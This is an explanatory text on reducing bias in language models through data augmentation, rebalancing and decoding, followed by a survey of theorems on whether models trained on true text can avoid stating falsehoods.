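Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences in which one group is swapped for another. For "The nurse said that she was tired", a program adds "The nurse said that he was tired". If it does this for every such sentence with either pronoun, the two become equally common after "The nurse said that", whatever their original shares were. Training on these frequencies no longer favors either pronoun.

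But swapping can make a true sentence false, as when "her" becomes "his" in "Florence Nightingale published her *Notes on Nursing* in 1859." To keep the corpus free of errors, a developer therefore has to restrict swapping to unnamed or fictional people. Other words can also keep the old association. If male characters in the corpus more often have certain hobbies, swapping only the pronouns balances the pronoun count but not the descriptions.

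Rebalancing leaves the sentences as they are but changes how often training uses them, so the target need not be equality. Suppose again that women are 88% of a country's nurses but 93% of the nurses in the text. Counting each sentence about a male nurse 1.8 times lowers women's share in the text to 88%, matching the workforce. Counting it 13.3 times lowers the share to 50%, which makes the text a less accurate record of the workforce than it was originally. The repetition may also make the model memorise the few sentences about men. Deleting sentences about women instead would avoid this but discard true facts.

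Choosing 50% makes the model's predictions measurably worse. When a text refers to a real nurse with a pronoun, a model that matches the workforce's gender shares has an average loss of 0.37 on that pronoun, compared with 0.69 for a balanced model. A developer may reasonably accept the poorer match for fictional characters or for ranking applicants, since workforce shares are not evidence about which applicant is qualified.

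Changing the training data doesn't guarantee a corresponding change in the finished assistant, so developers have to measure its output too. OLMo 3's post-training examples mostly linked occupations to men, yet the stories the model wrote shifted towards women.

### Reducing bias through decoding

Zhao and colleagues, who measured how image-labelling programs exaggerate gender differences, also proposed a remedy that needed no retraining. Their program labelled a whole set of images together and had to keep each activity's gender shares close to those in the training images. This reduced the exaggeration by about 40% for the activity labels, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the method aimed to match the training shares rather than make them equal, it removed only bias that the program had added. It also needs many outputs at once, so it can't be applied to a chatbot writing a single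 story.

A writing program can avoid some amplification of common patterns by sampling at a temperature of 1, but lower temperatures protect better against improbable errors. A low temperature can therefore suit factual answers but work poorly for inventing characters.

A program can choose a character's gender at random, with whatever probability the user wants, and put the result in the prompt before the model writes. It can then use a low temperature for the rest of the text without affecting the gender balance. This adds almost no computation, but it balances only the traits that someone has thought to list. For diffusion models such as LLaDA, filling in one word per step instead of four reduces bias amplification but takes four times as many steps.

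### What each remedy leaves untouched

The remedies address different causes of error, and none works equally well against missing facts, facts the model mixes up, and slanted training text.

| Remedy | Missing facts | Mixed-up facts | Slanted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and search | supplies them if a document exists | helps if the model follows the document | may repeat the documents' slant |
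| Training to decline | replaces some guesses but adds no facts | fails when the model is confidently wrong | no direct effect |
| Comparing samples | detects guesses that vary | misses errors that repeat | no effect |
| Checking claims against sources | removes unsupported claims | catches those that sources contradict | approves a one-sided set of true claims |
| Swapped or rebalanced text | adds no facts | may help rare cases if they get more weight | changes only the groups that developers choose |

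Combining remedies can overcome some of these limitations. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval alone answered 37.7% of questions correctly and 54.1% incorrectly. Adding TruthRL training changed those figures to 44.4% and 18.8%. The retrieved documents supplied some of the missing facts, and the training taught the model to decline more often when the documents didn't supply them.

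Bias from selective coverage is harder to correct with search, because the search results can have the same bias. A model asked how dangerous flying is may retrieve a hundred accurate crash reports and cite each one correctly. To answer well, it also needs the number of flights that landed safely, which it will find only if it searches for it.

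## Could a model learn from true text and never state a falsehood?

None of these remedies eliminates errors. Several researchers have proved theorems to the effect that nothing can, while Kalai and colleagues argue that it is easy to build a system that never states a falsehood. Both can be right, because the theorems concern systems that must do more than avoid falsehoods.

### Being right about every question

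*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that gives one answer to every question. A function f gives the right answers, and the model learns from any finite number of questions paired with those answers, so its training data contain no errors. By the paper's definition, the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

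Their proof uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed in the 19th century that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that a program can list all the models of some kind, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. All possible questions form another list, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now choose the right answers so that

f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, this could look as follows:

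| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| Model h₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model h₂ | no | no | **no** |
| Right answer f | no | no | yes |

Each right answer is the opposite of the one in bold above it, so every model is wrong at least once. If answers can be any string of text, f(sᵢ) can differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument covers all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing ones. They also prove that for any single model, however slow, there is a function f that it gets wrong.

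The f in these proofs is computable, so a program that computes it answers every question correctly. The proofs therefore don't show that any one set of right answers makes every possible program fail. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger result, that there is one standard of acceptable answers under which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs.

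A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that users ask too rarely for the errors to matter. In the construction by Xu and colleagues, model h₂₀ is wrong about s₂₀ and every later question. If users ask s₀ half of the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time and so on, only one in 2²⁰ of their questions, or about one in a million, will be one that h₂₀ gets wrong for this reason.

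The theorem implies very little about ordinary questions. People will only ever ask a finite number of questions, and a table can hold the right answers to all of them. The birthdays of everyone alive would fit in such a table, so computability doesn't explain why models get birthdays wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for errors on problems a model can compute. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas object in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that the definition is so strict that impossibility is easy to prove. For example, a learner that has seen the beginning of an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s cannot know the next digit.

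The theorem is more relevant to provably hard problems. A list of every n-character string from a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, about 1.1 quadrillion for n = 50. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another.

But a program doesn't have to state falsehoods about logic. It can search for a proof for an hour, answer "yes" if it finds one and otherwise say "I don't know". It will leave infinitely many questions unanswered, but if the proofs are valid it will never give a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues write that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models with external sources of knowledge. They claim that each model that does answer new questions would be wrong in some possible world, which need not be the real one.

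### Producing only valid statements

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study an easier task, in which a learner has to produce new valid strings but doesn't have to answer particular questions. They use "language" for any set of strings, which could be the set of all true statements. The learner plays against an opponent:

1. The opponent secretly chooses a language K from a list of candidates, which may be infinitely long. Every candidate contains infinitely many strings.
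2. It shows the learner the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually.
3. After each string, the learner has to produce one that it hasn't yet seen. Nobody tells it whether its string belongs to K.

The learner can check whether a string belongs to any candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces is in K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one learning method succeeds for every such list, whatever order the opponent chooses. In this setting, a learner given only true examples can eventually stop producing false ones.

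The result is surprising because Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that a learner often cannot work out which candidate is K. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. Both candidates remain possible however many even-length strings the learner sees. But the learner can produce another even-length string without knowing which candidate is right, because that string belongs to both.

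In the general method, the learner likewise tracks the candidates that contain every example so far and moves to smaller and smaller ones. Early on, its set may be too large and include invalid strings. Later, all its strings are valid, but they may come from an ever narrower part of K.

The learner never finds out when it has stopped making errors, and reaching that point may take impractically long. In another paper called *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) show that the number of examples required can be infeasible even for regular languages, the kind that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

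### False output or narrow output

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner could avoid generating invalid strings without narrowing its output. To see the difficulty, suppose a corpus contains only true sums, such as "2 + 3 = 5", and true statements that a house exists on Long Street, such as "Long Street has a number 12". The houses are numbered from 1 without gaps, and the street may end at any number or, as an idealisation, go on forever. So far, numbers 1 to 40 have appeared in the corpus.

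| Rule for writing new statements | If the street ends at 40 | If the street never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Write sums, but name no house above the highest one mentioned | all true, nothing missing | all true, but infinitely many houses are always missing |
| Write sums and name any house number | infinitely many possible falsehoods | all true, nothing missing |

A rule that switches between these options can't solve the problem. Suppose a rule eventually produced exactly the true statements for every possible street. An opponent could describe a street that ends at 40 until the rule stopped producing higher numbers. The rule would have to stop at some point, because the street might really end there. The opponent could then mention number 41 and wait for the rule to stop again, then mention 42, and so on. The resulting text describes an endless street, but the rule keeps stopping short and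 never settles on the full range.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every list of candidates from which a learner cannot identify K, and most lists of interest are of this kind. They call a model consistent if the probability that it can produce any invalid string goes to zero as the training text grows. They say it has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string missing from the training text goes to one.

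The core of their proof is an argument by contradiction. If a model could eventually produce exactly the true statements, the learner could test whether a statement was true by checking whether the model could produce it. The learner would then have examples of false statements as well as true ones, and Gold had shown that a learner with both can always identify K. But for these lists, a learner cannot identify K from true statements alone, so no such model exists.

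The proof requires a way to check what a model can produce, which Kalavasis and colleagues show is always possible for models that write one token at a time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) studied the same question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, and later work extended the impossibility result to generators whose possible outputs can't be checked.

Showing the learner statements labelled as false removes the conflict between consistency and breadth. It can assume that Long Street is endless until it sees "Long Street has a number 41" labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this works for every list of candidates, and they take the result as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. An error-free corpus could supply the same information in true sentences, such as "Long Street has no number 41", but people rarely write down which houses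 don't exist.

The theorem gives no error rate. A neural network that turns its scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula gives every string at least a tiny probability. If it samples from those probabilities, it has breadth but can also produce every falsehood, perhaps once in a trillion attempts. The theorem doesn't distinguish that model from one that is wrong half the time. The theorem also requires complete coverage, which few users need. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that allowing a model to miss a finite number of true statements doesn't help if its range of output eventually stops changing. But they also report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of K. On Long Street, a model that wrote only sums would always be accurate and would omit only the houses.

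### New truths and new falsehoods

The results on generation concern which statements a model can produce, not how often it produces them. Das and Srivastava connect the two through what they call innovation. Let U be the set of statements that the training text doesn't contain, H the set of false statements, and g the model's probabilities. The model innovates if

g(U) > 0

which means that it has some chance of writing a statement it has never seen. If the corpus is free of errors, every falsehood is in U, so a model that never innovates never states one.

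The reverse needs two assumptions. At most K statements are true (here K is a number), and the corpus gives no hint as to which unseen statements are among them, so that all are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If the model can write even one of them, it follows that

P(the model can state a falsehood) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

A further theorem gives a rate. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

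g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

When K is far smaller than |U|, nearly all of the model's new statements are therefore false. The formula doesn't include the number of training statements, so more text helps mainly by reducing how often the model makes new statements. Das and Srivastava also prove that a calibrated model makes new statements whenever the missing mass is above zero, which connects their result to the bound based on singletons.

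They tested the link with n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated reviews that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the test offers little evidence about factual errors.

The assumption that the corpus gives no hints about unseen statements is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. In their theory of scientific discovery, Uzunoglu and colleagues instead divide unseen statements into two groups. The frontier contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. In the remainder, true statements are as rare and as hard to recognise as under the original assumption. The expected ratio of discoveries (true statements absent from the training data) to falsehoods at the frontier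 is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the ratio is between 1:4 and 1:1.

They also derive limits on the share of all output that consists of discoveries. Let sr be the singleton rate and ρ the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. For a perfectly calibrated model and a very large corpus, the limits are approximately

α × (1 − ρ) × sr ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β × sr

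If sr is 20% and ρ is 50%, the example above gives a range of 2% to 10%. Miscalibration lowers the minimum and raises the maximum, so the limits are less informative for a badly calibrated model. The theorems also assume that the model doesn't give frontier statements the same probabilities as statements it has seen. Under these assumptions, a high singleton rate goes with both more new truths and more falsehoods.

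This trade-off applies to what a model proposes, but a system doesn't have to assert every proposal. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Someone can check a candidate counterexample by calculation before announcing it, and discard it if it fails. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback could reduce false output without stopping innovation. No calculation can verify a guess about a stranger's birthday, so the model has to find a source or abstain.

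### A system that never errs

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that falsehoods are inevitable by describing a simple program. It has a database of questions and answers, including "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator for well-formed problems such as 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database contains no mistakes, the program never states a falsehood.

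The database part never innovates, because it only repeats stored answers. The calculator does innovate, since it can state that 48,271 + 9,356 = 57,627 even if no training text contains that sum. The theorem of Das and Srivastava doesn't apply to the calculator, because a rule separates true sums from false ones, so unseen sums are not all equally likely to be true. The program also doesn't contradict the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, because it lacks breadth.

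A model that never states a falsehood is also consistent with the inequality that Kalai and colleagues derived from the task of recognising valid statements. The inequality gives a minimum error rate, which is reduced by δ, the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in true text. If the training text answers 90% of questions and responds to the other 10% with "I don't know", a model that always abstains gives that response 100% of the time. δ is then 0.9, and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because the cross-entropy loss keeps δ small. In the later journal version, they add that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ.

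The example disproves the claim that every possible system must state falsehoods, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots. The program can't summarise a report, write a letter or answer a question whose wording its designers didn't foresee. It can also easily determine when to abstain, since a question either matches an entry or doesn't. A neural network has no such list to check, only internal signals that are informative but imperfect.

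In the journal version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%, as calculated from the published scores.

A weaker model can sometimes avoid errors more easily than a stronger one by abstaining. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the research, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to determine whether it has enough to answer. The small model is still of no use to someone who needs an answer in Māori.

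### Two meanings of "inevitable"

The dispute is partly over what it means to call hallucination inevitable. Xu and colleagues mean that no model can learn to answer every question correctly whatever the right answers are. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable because a system can avoid false answers by abstaining. These claims are compatible, and each side accepts most of the other's. Xu and colleagues grant that silence prevents hallucination, and OpenAI states in its summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find.

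The two sides also agree that base models state falsehoods, but they disagree about general-purpose assistants. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", so they expect better scoring to make models more reliable. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without external aids should not make safety-critical decisions automatically, however developers train or prompt them. Which view is the better guide depends on how well a model can distinguish its sound inferences from its guesses. A model that does this well can abstain from most false statements and still say much that is new and true. Otherwise, its developers have to accept either more errors or many more refusals.

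The theorems don't determine how well a real model can avoid stating falsehoods after learning from true text. Xu and colleagues define the right answers so that they contradict the model. Kalavasis and colleagues consider what a model could say but not how often it would say it. Das and Srivastava assume that the corpus gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.
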